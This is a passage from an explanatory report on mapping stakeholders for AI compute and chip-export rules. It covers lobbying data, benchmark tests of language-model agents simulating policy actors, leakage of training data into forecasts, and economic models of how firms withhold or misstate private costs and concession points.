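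Researchers have tried to supply the missing positions. *CHORUS* contains more than 13 million positions that interest groups and individuals stated on bills in 17 state legislatures over 25 years. For Congress, *Large-N Bill Positions Data from MapLight.org* (2020) describes about 130,000 positions from 2005 to 2018, and warns that the research methods of MapLight, a transparency group, affect which positions appear. Kim (2025), in *Measuring Interest Group Positions on Legislation*, used AI to infer positions from lobbying reports, with separate categories for groups that wanted to amend a bill and groups that were only monitoring it. Those categories would be useful for compute rules, since a chipmaker that wants a higher threshold does not necessarily oppose having one. However, all three collections cover bills, while the American chip controls are agency rules.

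The amount a company spends lobbying on an issue reflects its size as well as its commitment. Suppose one company spends $10 million on 50 issues and another spends $300,000 on two, each dividing its money evenly. The first spends $200,000 on a chip rule, or 2% of its lobbying budget, and the second spends $150,000, or half of its budget. The dollar figure resembles weight in the five-actor example, so an analyst who entered it as commitment and then multiplied by power would count the larger company's size twice. These shares are difficult to calculate from federal reports, which give only a total and not the amount spent on each issue.

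Investor filings can show how much of a company's revenue a rule threatens. Investment is good evidence of commitment because a factory is hard to reverse, but a chipmaker may build one abroad for the subsidy, the customers or the tax rate, and only some of these reasons relate to export rules. Past compliance helps predict future compliance mainly when obeying was expensive and evasion was possible. A developer that filed every report under an old disclosure rule may have done so because each took only an afternoon, so its record is weak evidence of how it would respond to a compute cap.

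### From documents to scores

To combine many such documents, InfluenceMap's staff score each piece of evidence from −2 to +2. In its examples, a statement supporting renewable energy legislation earns +1, and a letter urging a policymaker to adopt emissions standards earns +2. Recent evidence counts most, and LobbyMap's *Comments and Questions* says that evidence more than five years old no longer counts.

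InfluenceMap's results include an Organization Score, from 0 for full opposition to climate policy to 100 for full support, and an Engagement Intensity score, which measures how active the company is regardless of its side. These correspond fairly well to position and commitment. A company below 5 for intensity gets no Organization Score, which avoids assigning a position to a firm that has said very little. InfluenceMap also scores each company's trade associations, giving more weight to those where the company has a board seat. This would matter for chipmakers, which can let an association make their least popular arguments.

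InfluenceMap's method does not measure power. InfluenceMap acknowledges that it can't assess how much one company affected a particular decision, or what happened inside the company. An analyst using this method for compute rules would therefore need another source for the power score, such as market share.

People also find it hard to place a document on an absolute scale. *Validating Political Position Predictions of Arguments* (2026) found much more agreement when people compared two arguments than when they scored each alone. An analyst with 40 comment letters on a licence rule could show readers two letters at a time, ask which commenter wants the stricter rule, and build the ranking from their answers.

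Language models can do much of the reading. *Stakeholder Suite* (Chenene, Rouhier and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that collects press articles, websites, social media posts and debate transcripts about energy projects, then labels each actor's arguments as for, against or neutral. Three annotators labelled 350 arguments to check it. On actors' arguments, the system's F1 score was 0.94 for opposition but only 0.63 for support. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a method's labels that are right with the share of true cases it finds. If the same were true of compute rules, an analyst could trust the system's list of opponents more than its list of supporters.

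Linking actors to one another is even less certain. Suresh, Radojevic and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Lobby Influence in the European Parliament*, compared lobby groups' position papers with members' speeches to find who might be influencing whom. They had no list of true links, so they checked their results against retweets and disclosed meetings. Their best method would rank a linked pair above an unlinked pair about 77% of the time. But a member's speeches may resemble a lobby group's papers because she already agreed with the group.

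### GPS-Bench

*GPS-BENCH* (Le, Bui and colleagues, September 2026) tests whether such records can predict how an AI policy affects people and organisations. The benchmark contains the full text of 1,233 policy instruments, such as bills, laws and export rules, and sorts stakeholders into 34 roles. The evidence on each actor comes from sources such as votes, lobbying disclosures, company filings and trade figures. Every item is dated, so that a simulated actor can receive only what was public before the decision. Measures from before 2024 are for training, and those from 2024 onwards are for testing.

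Human annotators coded 679 cases, and a language model coded another 4,235 from retrieved documents. Le and colleagues use the model's labels for training and, with one exception, not for testing. They also distinguish actors that verifiably did nothing from actors they lack evidence about. For the US CHIPS Act, they record that Huawei and ZTE took no public action. A forecaster should be able to predict inaction too, but many datasets would leave such entries blank.

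The benchmark scores three predictions: whether a measure passes, which of the 34 roles it materially affects, and whether it helps or harms each affected actor. Predicting that a rule will harm a chipmaker leaves open whether the company will sue, redesign its product or do nothing. Whether a measure helps or harms an actor can also be a matter of opinion. Le and colleagues count Intel as harmed by the CHIPS Act, although it received money, because the government later turned the grants into a stake of roughly 10% in the company. An analyst who cared more about Intel's cash than its independence might code it as helped.

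The measure for help or harm is macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for the two answers, so that a method can't do well by always giving the commoner one. Le and colleagues compared several ways of using a language model without training it further:

| Method | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Always give the commoner answer | 0.39 |
| One joint judgement about all the actors | 0.77 |
| A separate agent for each actor | 0.65 |
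| Separate agents that see the others' answers and revise once | 0.64 |
| Separate agents that exchange messages for three rounds | 0.70 |

Giving each actor its own agent made the forecasts worse than having one model consider all the actors together. Le and colleagues explain that harm is often relative: a rule that restricts online platforms may help regulators and consumers, which is easier to see when one model considers all three. A typical measure affects about five of the 34 roles, but the separate agents said far more often that it affected theirs. The joint method scored 0.39 at identifying the affected roles, and the separate agents scored 0.28. An analyst who asks every trade association whether a compute rule affects its members should likewise expect too many to say yes.

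Communication seems to have recovered some of the lost information, but more communication didn't help. In a longer test on 20 measures, agents scored 0.735 before communicating. After up to 20 rounds, those that debated held steady, while those that tried to persuade chosen partners fell to 0.65. Green's human role-players did much better than people working alone, but that result may not carry over to simulated ones, because Green scored the decision that the parties reached, while these tests scored whether a policy was good or bad for each party.

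Le and colleagues then fine-tuned a small model on the benchmark's own cases. On a human-checked test set, it scored 0.604 before fine-tuning, 0.630 after training on the model-written labels, 0.673 after training on the human ones and 0.716 after training on both. On a larger set of 1,331 pairs of measures and roles, which merges the actors into 12 broader roles, the fine-tuned model scored 0.85, while two much larger models without this fine-tuning scored 0.56 and 0.67.

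Le and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning is the best method. They may be right, but the 0.716 and the joint method's 0.77 come from different tests, so comparing them can't show whether it is. The 0.85 comes from the only test that includes labels written by a language model. A system trained on that model's labels might score well partly because it has learned how that model tends to label.

### Describing what an actor wants

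Most stakeholder maps begin by describing each actor's objectives. Le and colleagues tested whether this helps by giving each agent a short account of what its actor does, wants and fears. Insurers, for example, were described as wanting actuarial freedom and fearing mandates. With separate agents, the description raised the score from 0.64 to 0.70 for GPT-3.5 and from 0.56 to 0.64 for the Chinese model Qwen, but lowered it from 0.61 to 0.45 for DeepSeek, also Chinese. When the agents also saw 16 examples of how earlier measures had affected actors, all three models scored between 0.70 and 0.72.

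Added detail can do more harm when a model makes it up. *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (2025) simulated American presidential elections with invented voters. As the models wrote more of each voter's description, the results moved left and further from the real ones, until every state voted Democratic. A long, fluent profile of a chipmaker may likewise reflect the model's assumptions more than the chipmaker's conduct, so documented past cases are a safer basis for a simulated actor.

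### Predicting what an actor will do

For someone preparing a compute rule, the most important test is whether the method can predict how actors will respond. Le and colleagues gave a model a list of 15 actions, including complying, lobbying, suing and adapting, and let it choose any number of them or none. They tested it on 2,466 actor-measure pairs, and in about half of these the actor had taken no public action. They scored the predictions with micro-F1, which pools all the predicted actions before calculating F1.

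The results were poor. Always answering "comply" scored 0.12. DeepSeek scored 0.15 without the actor's history and 0.18 with it, and Qwen scored 0.13 without it and 0.25 with it. Other ways of presenting the history, such as giving the actor's stated motive for each past action, scored at most 0.24. Qwen was better than DeepSeek at naming actions, but in these further tests it correctly predicted inaction in no more than 5% of the cases where the actor did nothing, so an official who relied on it would prepare for a reaction from almost everybody.

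Le and colleagues also asked a separate model to judge from the predicted response whether the policy helped or harmed the actor. It was right 62% of the time, the same as always giving the more common answer. This suggests that it is much easier to know that a rule will hurt a cloud company than to know what the company will do about it.

The public record is more useful for reconstructing some actors than others. In a pilot, Le and colleagues reconstructed legislators' behaviour with a score of 0.94, companies' with 0.69 and agencies' with 0.57. The scores don't all use the same measure, so the comparison is rough. A gap between legislators and agencies is plausible, though, because legislators vote often and choose from fixed options, while an agency may say nothing for a year and then issue a rule. This matters for compute rules in the United States, which have come largely from an agency,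 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS).

### Thirteen actors and the 2022 chip controls

Le and colleagues also simulated the export controls that the United States imposed on advanced chips in October 2022. The 13 actors included the American and Chinese governments, American chipmakers, Chinese chip factories and AI labs, foreign toolmakers, TSMC, the EU, India and Taiwan. Each agent received a documented history, a list of objectives and red lines, and some background from published scenarios such as *AI 2027*.

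The agents first spent ten rounds trying to persuade one another. They changed their stance on one of 370 occasions when DeepSeek played the parts, and on 13 of 390 when Qwen did. The agents for American politicians favoured expanding the controls, while most of those for commercial actors on both sides of the Pacific favoured adjusting the thresholds. The agent for China's government favoured keeping the controls because they justified the government's drive for self-reliance. This possibility is worth considering because a scale based on public statements would place Beijing at the opposite end.

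The agents then proposed joint actions, such as shared funds and factories, which others could accept or reject. They formed 77 coalitions in six rounds, and none paired an American actor with a Chinese one. One group planned an Arizona factory that would exclude China, and the other planned a $50 billion Chinese chip fund. When Le and colleagues instructed every agent to include a rival, 37 of 72 coalitions paired American and Chinese actors. One coalition proposed a category of less powerful chips that both countries would verify and allow.

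Le and colleagues acknowledge that the instruction produced the contrast, so neither the zero nor the 37 shows how likely a deal was. As with the role-plays, the simulation is more useful for its list of possible deals.

The lack of persuasion is also hard to interpret. Le and colleagues attribute it to the actors' material interests, which is plausible, but they had given the agents red lines in advance, so the agents may have just been following instructions. One agent did change its position, in an exchange about joint action. The American executive had planned to lower the thresholds to cover Nvidia's A800 and H800 chips, but the chipmakers' agent persuaded it to accept more lenient, "calibrated" limits. BIS's actual rules were tightened in 2023 and covered both chips, so the bargaining made the forecast less accurate.

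Nvidia announced the A800 and H800 only after the October 2022 controls, so an agent restricted to earlier evidence should have had no information about them. Le and colleagues had removed later events from the evidence they supplied, but the model evidently still contained information about them.

Public commitments provided a better check in another case, a US programme to give researchers access to compute. The agents for Nvidia and Microsoft each proposed the other company as a partner without seeing the other's proposal. The simulation was right that both would contribute, as Nvidia committed $30 million and Microsoft $20 million. It was wrong about the partnership, because the companies had no deal with each other and were two of six firms that made separate commitments to the government programme.

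### What the models may already have known

This kind of memory, called leakage, affects the whole benchmark. Le and colleagues chose GPT-3.5 as their main model because its training data supposedly ended in September 2021, well before the test period. When they asked it about six outcomes from 2023 or later, it got four right. Either its training data extended past that date or some answers were easy to guess. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, got all six. A small Qwen model got only one but reproduced many recent events when prompted differently, so a model can fail this check and still have memorized the answers.

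The problem won't disappear as models improve. The action forecasts came from models that date from 2024 or earlier. Newer models would probably reason better about a chipmaker's options, but their training data would also include more about what the chipmaker did.

Le and colleagues describe an earlier system that researchers tested by changing the facts of real cases, to separate reasoning from memory. In one case, they moved a bill to license advanced AI, which a governor had vetoed, to the week after a hypothetical catastrophic AI attack. The predicted chance of adoption rose to 82%. The prediction flipped as expected in all five such cases, which suggests that the model wasn't merely reproducing memorized outcomes. But the researchers chose the expected answers themselves, so the test shows that the model's predictions matched their expectations about politics, not that those expectations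 were correct.

Forecasts of whether a measure will pass can also score well without using the measure's content, which is a further weakness. Le and colleagues score them by balanced accuracy, the average of a method's accuracy on measures that passed and on measures that failed. A model given the measure's text scored 0.80, and one also given the events leading up to it scored 0.89. The jurisdiction alone was enough to score 0.86, because the collection contains many failures from some places and mostly successes from others. On 329 American bills, where that shortcut was unavailable, models given only the title scored between 0.51 and 0.55, barely above chance. A version with simulated actors reached 0.96, but Le and colleagues classify it as contaminated by leakage.

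Recent political events helped to predict whether a measure would pass, but they worsened the joint method's forecasts of whom it would help or harm, at least on the 17 measures where Le and colleagues tried it. An analyst might therefore include recent political history when asking a model whether a rule will be adopted, and omit it when asking whom the rule would hurt.

A cleaner test is to record predictions before anyone knows the outcomes. Le and colleagues have stored 68 dated forecasts about pending measures, which they will score after the current US Congress ends on 3 January 2027. The scores will show whether the method can predict which measures pass, but not whether it can predict how firms respond.

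The documents have gaps whatever test date is chosen. Le and colleagues note that the public record covers lobbying, litigation and formal enforcement better than private negotiation, and firms have some control over what enters it. If a chipmaker privately offers to drop a customer in exchange for a faster licence, the record may contain only the licence. An agent trained on that record would learn that the agency was lenient, but not that the chipmaker had offered a concession in return.

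### How other simulations were checked

Researchers still rarely compare language-model simulations with real events. *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025) reviewed 35 such simulations. Fifteen relied solely on whether people found the behaviour believable, and another seven used this as their main test. Language models are good at writing believable text, so this is a particularly weak check on them.

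Simulations of central banks are easier to check, because the committee announces its decision publicly. *FedSight AI* (Hou, Rao and colleagues, 2025) had agents play the members of the US Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee, read economic data, debate and vote. The best version was right 93.75% of the time on meetings in 2023 and 2024, equivalent to 15 out of 16. Predicting no change at every one of the 16 scheduled meetings would have been right nine times, so the result is impressive if the model didn't already know the decisions. *Modeling Hawkish-Dovish Latent Beliefs in Multi-Agent Debate-Based LLMs* (2025) simulates the same committee. But the Fed meets on a fixed schedule and chooses among a few interest rates, while a chipmaker facing a new licence rule has many more options and no deadline.

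The European Parliament study also checked its predictions against a real record, in this case how individual members voted. Its models leaned towards the centre-left, both when predicting votes and when deciding whether to stick to a member's position. An average accuracy score can hide a bias like this, so someone simulating legislators' votes on a compute rule should check whether the mistakes mostly favour one side.

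In *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026) checked their simulation against public opinion instead. A language model wrote stories about harms from AI, rewrote them as if certain policies were in force, and rated how much the harm had decreased. Barnett and colleagues aligned these ratings with those of ordinary people, and they say the ratings measure *perceived* harm reduction, not the actual effect. Their method could help a government find out which AI policies people think would work, but it wouldn't show whether companies would comply.

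A simulation can also be useful without an accuracy score. *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (2025) describes a year of work with a university's emergency planners on a simulation of a large campus gathering, which grew to 13,000 agents. It recommends starting with scenarios that users can verify and using early versions to draw out knowledge they haven't written down. An export-control agency could draw out such knowledge by asking its licensing officers what a simulated chipmaker got wrong, and their corrections might be more useful than the simulation's forecast.

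Some validation compares one model with another. On 14 of 15 questions, the earlier system that Le and colleagues describe chose the same policy as most of a panel of language models playing experts. Le and colleagues say they haven't tested whether it agrees with human experts.

A simulation, like the bargaining models, can predict the right outcome from the wrong causes. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) argues that a modeller who claims to explain an outcome has to do more than reproduce it. If a simulated chipmaker applied for licences because it feared a fine, but the real one applied because a competitor had just received a licence, an official who raised the fine would be acting on the wrong cause.

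## What firms withhold, and how each method fails

A chipmaker knows why it applied for a licence, but an official usually has to guess. Many other facts that belong on a stakeholder map are also *private information*, which an actor has about its own costs, plans or capacity and the analyst can't observe. Six kinds matter most for compute rules.

| Private fact | What the analyst needs it for | Who else may know part of it |
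|---|---|---|
| Compute used in past training runs | Whether a threshold already covers the developer | Its cloud provider |
| Planned training runs | Whether the threshold will cover it next year | Its cloud provider and chip supplier |
| Stocks of chips | How long it could manage without new ones | Its suppliers |
| Cost of complying | Its position, and how much of its power it will use | Competitors with similar systems |
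| Ability to relocate | Whether a threat to leave gives it power | Foreign governments courting it |
| Concession point | How long it will hold its position | Perhaps its lawyers |

The concession point is the strictest rule a firm would accept rather than sue, move or close a product line. It is probably the hardest of the six to discover, because only a few executives may know it, or they may not have decided yet. A firm may also not know what it would cost to move a data centre until it asks for quotes.

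### Why firms keep quiet

Firms have several innocent reasons to withhold information. A competitor who knew how much compute went into a model could estimate what it cost and how efficiently the developer had trained it. A list of where a company keeps its chips would help thieves and hackers. Lawyers worry that a cost estimate written for a ministry will turn up in a lawsuit or contradict what the company told its investors.

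In *strategic misrepresentation*, a firm hides or distorts a fact because it expects worse treatment if others learn the truth. For example, a cloud company that could vet its customers within a month might say it needs a year.

A firm's motive for withholding information affects what an analyst can infer from its silence. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* distinguishes models in which people can lie freely from models in which they can withhold information but can't lie. If a developer could prove that its training runs were small, and had no other reason to keep them secret, refusing to prove it would look suspicious. Suppose half of all developers will exceed a threshold next year, and all of those stay silent about their plans. If only 20% of the others are silent too, a developer's silence raises the probability that it will exceed the threshold from 50% to 83%. If 80% of the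 others are silent, because they fear competitors, the probability rises only to 56%.

An analyst can sometimes tell why a firm is withholding a figure by looking at who still receives it. A firm worried about competitors may refuse to publish the figure but give it to officials in confidence. A firm trying to mislead officials has more reason to withhold it from them.

### How much AI companies disclose

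The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI developers on 100 indicators, nine of which concern compute. Wan, Klyman and colleagues report in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to just over 40 in 2025. The fall is hard to interpret because they also changed the indicators and made several harder to satisfy.

The 2025 edition also added Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, and all four scored badly. Without them the 2025 average would have been about 49, so they account for roughly half of the fall in the average. But seven of the nine companies in both editions scored lower in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit their own reports also fell, from 74% to 30%. That may be better evidence of reluctance to disclose than the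 scores are, though tougher indicators could have discouraged some companies from submitting reports.

Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) lists training compute among four topics on which the whole industry is opaque. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed that it had used 6 × 10^23 FLOP to train its model, about a seventeenth of the European threshold of 10^25. In 2025 it gave no figure. Unless its newer model was far larger, it was still well below the threshold, which suggests that regulation isn't always the reason firms withhold this information.

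Customers may have more influence. Stanford CRFM found that the four companies that sell mainly to businesses scored about five times as many points as the rest on the resources used to build a model, such as data and compute. Wan and colleagues suggest that the largest American developers want to avoid a very low score but have little incentive to earn a high one.

The Index came out in December 2025, so it has no figures for the closed models of 2026, which developers keep on their own servers. If a developer hasn't published its training compute, outsiders have to estimate it from clues such as the number of chips and the length of the training run.

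### What a firm can credibly say

Officials could also ask firms directly. Economists use *cheap talk* for a message that the speaker can send without expense or penalty and the listener can't check. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out how much such a message can convey when the speaker and listener want somewhat different things.

Suppose an agency must decide how many days to give a chipmaker before a licence rule takes effect. The chipmaker knows how many it needs, and the agency considers every number from 0 to 100 equally likely. The agency wants to allow exactly the time needed, while the chipmaker wants 10 days more. If the agency believed the chipmaker, a chipmaker that needed 30 days would ask for 40. The agency would learn to subtract 10, the chipmaker would start adding 20, and soon the agency could no longer work out the exact time needed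 from the request.

A vaguer answer can still be honest. The chipmaker can tell the agency which of several ranges its true number falls in, provided the ranges are the right size. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, a set of MIT course slides, gives the formula for the cut-offs between them:

θₙ₊₁ = 2θₙ − θₙ₋₁ + 4b,

where each θ is a cut-off and b is the difference between what the two sides want. With b = 10 and a single cut-off between 0 and 100, this becomes 100 = 2θ + 40, so θ = 30. The chipmaker can credibly say "less than 30 days" or "more than 30 days", and the agency responds with the middle of the range, 15 or 65. A chipmaker that needs exactly 30 days would like 40, which is 25 days from either answer. One that needs fewer prefers to get 15, and one that needs more prefers 65, so neither gains by lying.

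If the chipmaker wanted only 5 extra days, it could credibly indicate which of three ranges its true need fell in, with cut-offs at about 13 and 47 days. If it wanted 10, the agency could conclude from "we need 80 days" only that the chipmaker needed more than 30. If it wanted 25 or more, its statements would be uninformative. An analyst therefore has to estimate how far a firm's interests diverge from the agency's before deciding how much to rely on what the firm says.

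Firms may be more truthful about which harm is greater than about how large each harm is. In one of Wolitzky's examples, a seller has two goods and the buyer will take at most one. The seller wants a sale of either, so she can honestly say which is better, and doing so raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds. A chipmaker that will get only one clause of a rule changed has a similar reason to say which clause hurts it more, even if nobody should believe its figure for the damage. Wolitzky doubts that such results are robust, because a slight preference for selling one of the goods could determine what the seller says. A chipmaker might likewise name the clause that burdens its competitor less.

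### Threats to sue

The point at which a firm would concede is harder to learn because the firm gains from appearing tougher than it is. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon asks why states fight when both could avoid the losses of war by agreeing to the likely result in advance. He notes that economists have asked the same question about lawsuits.

In Fearon's example, two sides are dividing $100, and each would lose $20 by fighting. If each has an even chance of winning, each expects $30 from a fight, so both would prefer any split that gives them more. But if each is certain it will win, each expects $80, and no split can satisfy both. The two sides could hold such conflicting beliefs because each has information the other lacks. But they could then compare their evidence and settle, so Fearon argues that ignorance alone can't explain the fight and that something must also be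 stopping them from sharing what they know.

He answers that each side can gain by misrepresenting it. Suppose an agency thinks a chipmaker will sue over any rule stricter than a certain limit, which is equally likely to be 40 or 70. The agency values a rule by its strictness, and a lawsuit would leave it with an outcome worth 20. Imposing 40 gives the agency 40 for certain, while imposing 70 gives it an even chance of 70 or 20, an average of 45. The agency therefore imposes 70 and accepts a 50% chance of a lawsuit.

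A chipmaker whose limit is 40 would like to say so and avoid the lawsuit. But one whose limit is 70 would say the same thing, so the agency learns nothing from the statement. In Fearon's model, announcements that require no spending and carry no penalty generally leave the risk of conflict unchanged. An announcement becomes informative when the announcer has to spend something to make it or would suffer for abandoning it, as when a state mobilises troops or its leaders would lose political support by backing down. A chipmaker could similarly hire a litigation team, start building abroad, or promise its shareholders that it will fight the rule.

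Firms may also hide their strengths. Fearon points out that a state may conceal a capability if revealing it would let an opponent prepare. Similarly, a chipmaker with a design just under the limit has good reason to keep it secret until the rule is final. An analyst who discounts the company's complaints will correct for its exaggerations but won't learn about the new chip.

Even a very good analyst may be unable to explain why a particular lawsuit happened. *War Is in the Error Term* argues, in reply to Fearon, that explaining an individual war amounts to explaining why a coin came up heads. If a lawsuit depends on a fact the chipmaker hid from the agency, an outsider can at best estimate how likely the lawsuit was.

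### Paying for the truth

A regulator has an advantage over an analyst because it can change what the firm gains by answering. In *Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Costs* (1982), Baron and Myerson designed prices and subsidies that depend on the costs a firm reports. Their policy never forces the firm into a loss and gives it no incentive to misreport.

Their idea also applies to a hypothetical rule on vetting data-centre customers. An agency wants a cloud company to carry out 1,000 checks and will pay for them. Each check costs the company either $100 or $150, and only the company knows which. If the agency pays whatever cost the company claims, a company whose cost is $100 will claim $150 and keep the extra $50,000.

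Instead, the agency can offer two contracts, one for 1,000 checks at $120,000 and one for 400 checks at $60,000. A high-cost company would lose $30,000 on the large contract, so it takes the small one and breaks even. A low-cost company makes $20,000 on either, so it gains nothing by pretending that its costs are high. Adding a dollar to the large contract would make the low-cost company prefer it, so each company's choice would reveal its costs. To get this information, the agency pays a low-cost company $20,000 more than the work costs and gets 600 fewer checks from a high-cost one.

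Armstrong and Sappington, in *Toward a Synthesis of Models of Regulatory Policy Design with Limited Information*, describe the same pattern in the standard model, where a firm's costs are either low or high. The low-cost firm earns extra profit because the regulator doesn't know its costs, while the high-cost firm earns none and charges a higher price than it would if the regulator knew.

A firm's incentives to misreport its costs can offset one another. A cloud company with an automated vetting system has a large fixed cost and a small cost per customer, while one that relies on staff has the reverse. If the regulator knows about this trade-off, a company that exaggerates one cost has to understate the other. In some cases the regulator can then do as well as if it knew both costs.

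Compute rules seldom come with payments. In *Regulating a monopolist with uncertain costs without transfers*, Amador and Bagwell (2022) find that without payments the best policy can be a simple cap on the firm's price. The cap applies whatever costs the firm reports, so it gives the firm little reason to reveal them. An analyst who phones a company can offer no payments and has no legal powers, so the cost the company states is weak evidence unless it comes with documents that someone can check.

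### Predicted and actual costs

Environmental and workplace rules provide some evidence of how wrong industry's cost claims can be. *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?* (Simpson, 2011) describes Hart Hodges's 1997 study of 12 such rules. Industry's predictions were too high every time, and in 11 cases they were more than double the later figure. An older study found that industry overestimated capital spending for four of five rules, while the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) overestimated it for three.

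*On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 1999) covers only estimates by government agencies. These were too high for 12 of 25 rules and too low for six. Some rules cost less than estimated because they reduced pollution less than expected. A compute reporting rule could likewise cost less than estimated if many firms ignore it.

Some of the best-known comparisons are weaker than they look. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Government Regulation Costs Lower, Benefits Greater Than Industry Estimates* (2015) compares carmakers' initial estimate for catalytic converters, $860 a car, with a National Academy of Sciences figure of $288, but that figure was also an estimate, published before the rule took effect. Harrington and colleagues criticise Hodges's work for including such comparisons. Their own example is American limits on sulphur dioxide, where industry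 forecast costs as high as $1,500 a ton and companies later traded permits for about $150. A permit price reflects the cost of removing one more ton, not the average cost, but the gap is still very large.

Firms may exaggerate costs, but Harrington and colleagues note that they may also sincerely overlook cheaper methods that they will discover once they have to comply. The carmakers may have done both. According to Pew Charitable Trusts, they never doubted that catalytic converters would work. General Motors and Ford sued to delay the deadline, then used the extra time to research better converters. A stakeholder map that recorded only their opposition would have omitted one of their aims, which was to gain time.

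Simpson also warns that forecasts can exceed actual costs on average, as a ratio, without being biased. Suppose a rule is equally likely to cost 50 or 150 and a forecaster honestly predicts 100. The forecast will be double the cost half the time and two-thirds of it the other half, so the average ratio is 1.33 even though the forecast is unbiased. Costs may also be skewed, with a few very high ones raising the mean, in which case most honest forecasts will be too high. Simpson tested regulators' estimates for 18 rules and couldn't reject the hypothesis that they were unbiased, although individual estimates ranged from a fifth of the later figure to 11 times it.

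This is a good defence of regulators but a weak one for industry. In one of Simpson's examples of a skewed distribution, about 59% of costs fall below the mean. Unbiased forecasts would then be too high in all 12 of Hodges's cases only about once in 500 times. Those cases weren't a random sample, so the odds are only a rough guide, but industry probably did exaggerate.

Some rules reward firms for understating their costs, so halving every cost claim would still be a mistake. Harrington and colleagues cite theoretical work in which firms facing a pollution fee want the regulator to think that cutting pollution is cheap, so that a low fee seems sufficient. Firms facing tradeable permits want it to seem expensive, so that the regulator issues more permits. AI companies would likewise have reason to understate the cost of cutting compute under a fee per FLOP, and to overstate it under the tradeable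 compute allowances that Bornstein and Bedi propose. A firm may also welcome a rule that hurts its competitors more. Du Pont may have supported phasing out ozone-destroying chemicals partly for this reason, since it owned patents on substitutes.

Researchers know more about how firms complied with regulations than about the total costs. *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton, 2021) examined studies of 13 EPA rules and found that most dealt with compliance strategies, while some covered parts of the cost per unit. The strategies may be more useful than the costs for a stakeholder map, since the analyst wants to know what firms will do.

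### One wrong score

The five-actor example shows how a single secret can distort a formal model's results. The developer's stated position was 40, and the analyst scored its commitment at 0.9. Suppose one or both of these numbers are wrong and every other input is right.

| True scores | Weighted mean | Weighted median |
|---|---|---|
| As in the original table | 46.9 | 40 |
| Developer's position is 10 | 37.4 | 10 |
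| Developer's commitment is 0.4 | 48.4 | 60 |
| Both | 43.3 | 60 |

The developer has 72 of the 226 units of weight, or 32%, so a 30-point error in its position moves the weighted mean by about 9.6 points. The same error moves the weighted median by the full 30 points, because the median is the developer's position.

The commitment error moves the median by changing which actor occupies the middle. At a commitment of 0.4, the developer's weight falls from 72 to 32 and the total falls to 186. The chipmaker and the developer together now have 88, short of the 93 needed for half, so the median moves to the executive at 60. The switch happens at a commitment of 0.525. Even a large error in the developer's commitment doesn't affect the median if the estimate and the true value are both above that figure, but the forecast jumps by 20 points just below it.

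The mean is less sensitive. When both scores are wrong, the errors partly cancel and the mean moves only 3.6 points, so a nearly correct forecast could hide two bad scores.

### Panels, role-plays and records

When experts on a panel rely on the same source, their agreement can hide a gap in their knowledge. Suppose five experts estimate the chance that a chipmaker will sue, and each is typically wrong by 20 percentage points. If their errors are independent, averaging cuts the typical error to about 9 points. If they all relied on the same interview with the chief executive, and it accounts for 80% of the variance in their errors, the average is typically wrong by about 18 points, hardly better than one expert. Their answers still differ from the average by only about 9 points, so the panel looks confident.

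Weighting the experts by their track record may not help, because an expert can be very well calibrated on past export rules and still not know about a chipmaker's secret redesign. It is more useful to ask each expert where the information came from, because five experts who share one source should count as little more than one.

In a role-play, the analyst has to guess what to put in the players' private instructions. If the guess is wrong, the players may negotiate realistically but represent a company unlike the real one. Running more groups with the same brief won't reveal the mistake.

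The analyst can instead write two briefs, one telling the chipmaker's players that the affected sales are minor and the other that they are vital. Suppose the chipmaker sues in six of 20 groups with the first brief and 15 of 20 with the second. The forecast then depends mainly on how important the sales are, which the role-play can't establish. If the analyst thinks there is a 70% chance that the sales are minor, the combined forecast of a lawsuit is 0.7 × 30% + 0.3 × 75%, or about 44%.

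Reconstruction from public records can mislead even when every motive and action in the file is real, because the file may be unrepresentative. Suppose a chipmaker has had 15 disputes with officials, sued in five and conceded in ten. If eight of the concessions were private, the public record contains five lawsuits and two concessions. The company appears to sue in 71% of disputes, when it actually sues in 33%. Adding more documents of the same kind won't fix this. A company that preferred to look cooperative could distort the record the other way by announcing its concessions and keeping its threats private.

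### Asking insiders

Asking people who know often fails because they aren't free to talk. A chipmaker's sales director may have signed a confidentiality agreement, and if the company is listed, the law may restrict what she can reveal about unpublished plans. Former staff are often still bound by similar agreements, and their knowledge goes out of date. A cloud provider can see a developer's chip use but owes its customer confidentiality, and officials who read licence applications usually can't share them.

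People who are free to talk may be unrepresentative. A company's lobbyist has permission to speak because the company trusts her to make its case. A former employee who speaks out may have a grievance, or may be the only person willing to correct a false claim. The analyst can't assume that either is lying, but should ask why each is talking when their colleagues aren't.

Excluding everyone with a stake would be too strict. In the cheap-talk example, an analyst who knows only that the chipmaker needs between 0 and 100 days, and guesses 50, will typically be off by 29 days. If the chipmaker says only whether it needs more or less than 30, the typical error falls to about 18. That makes the chipmaker more useful than an impartial professor whose guesses are typically off by 25 days, though the professor would be the better source if the chipmaker wanted 25 or more extra days.

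Insiders with different interests can also check one another. A chipmaker may want to exaggerate how many chips a foreign data centre needs, while a rival supplier may want to understate the number. Wolitzky describes models in which two informed people tell the truth because the listener will do something both dislike if their stories conflict. He cautions that one of the simplest of these models isn't necessarily realistic. An analyst without legal powers also has little to threaten insiders with. Still, a figure is better supported when two people with opposing interests agree on it than when two allies do.

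### When a rough map is good enough

Officials can often use stakeholder mapping without knowing every secret. In the five-actor example, the campaign groups could privately want anything from 40 to 100, and the chipmaker anything from 0 to 40, without changing the median.

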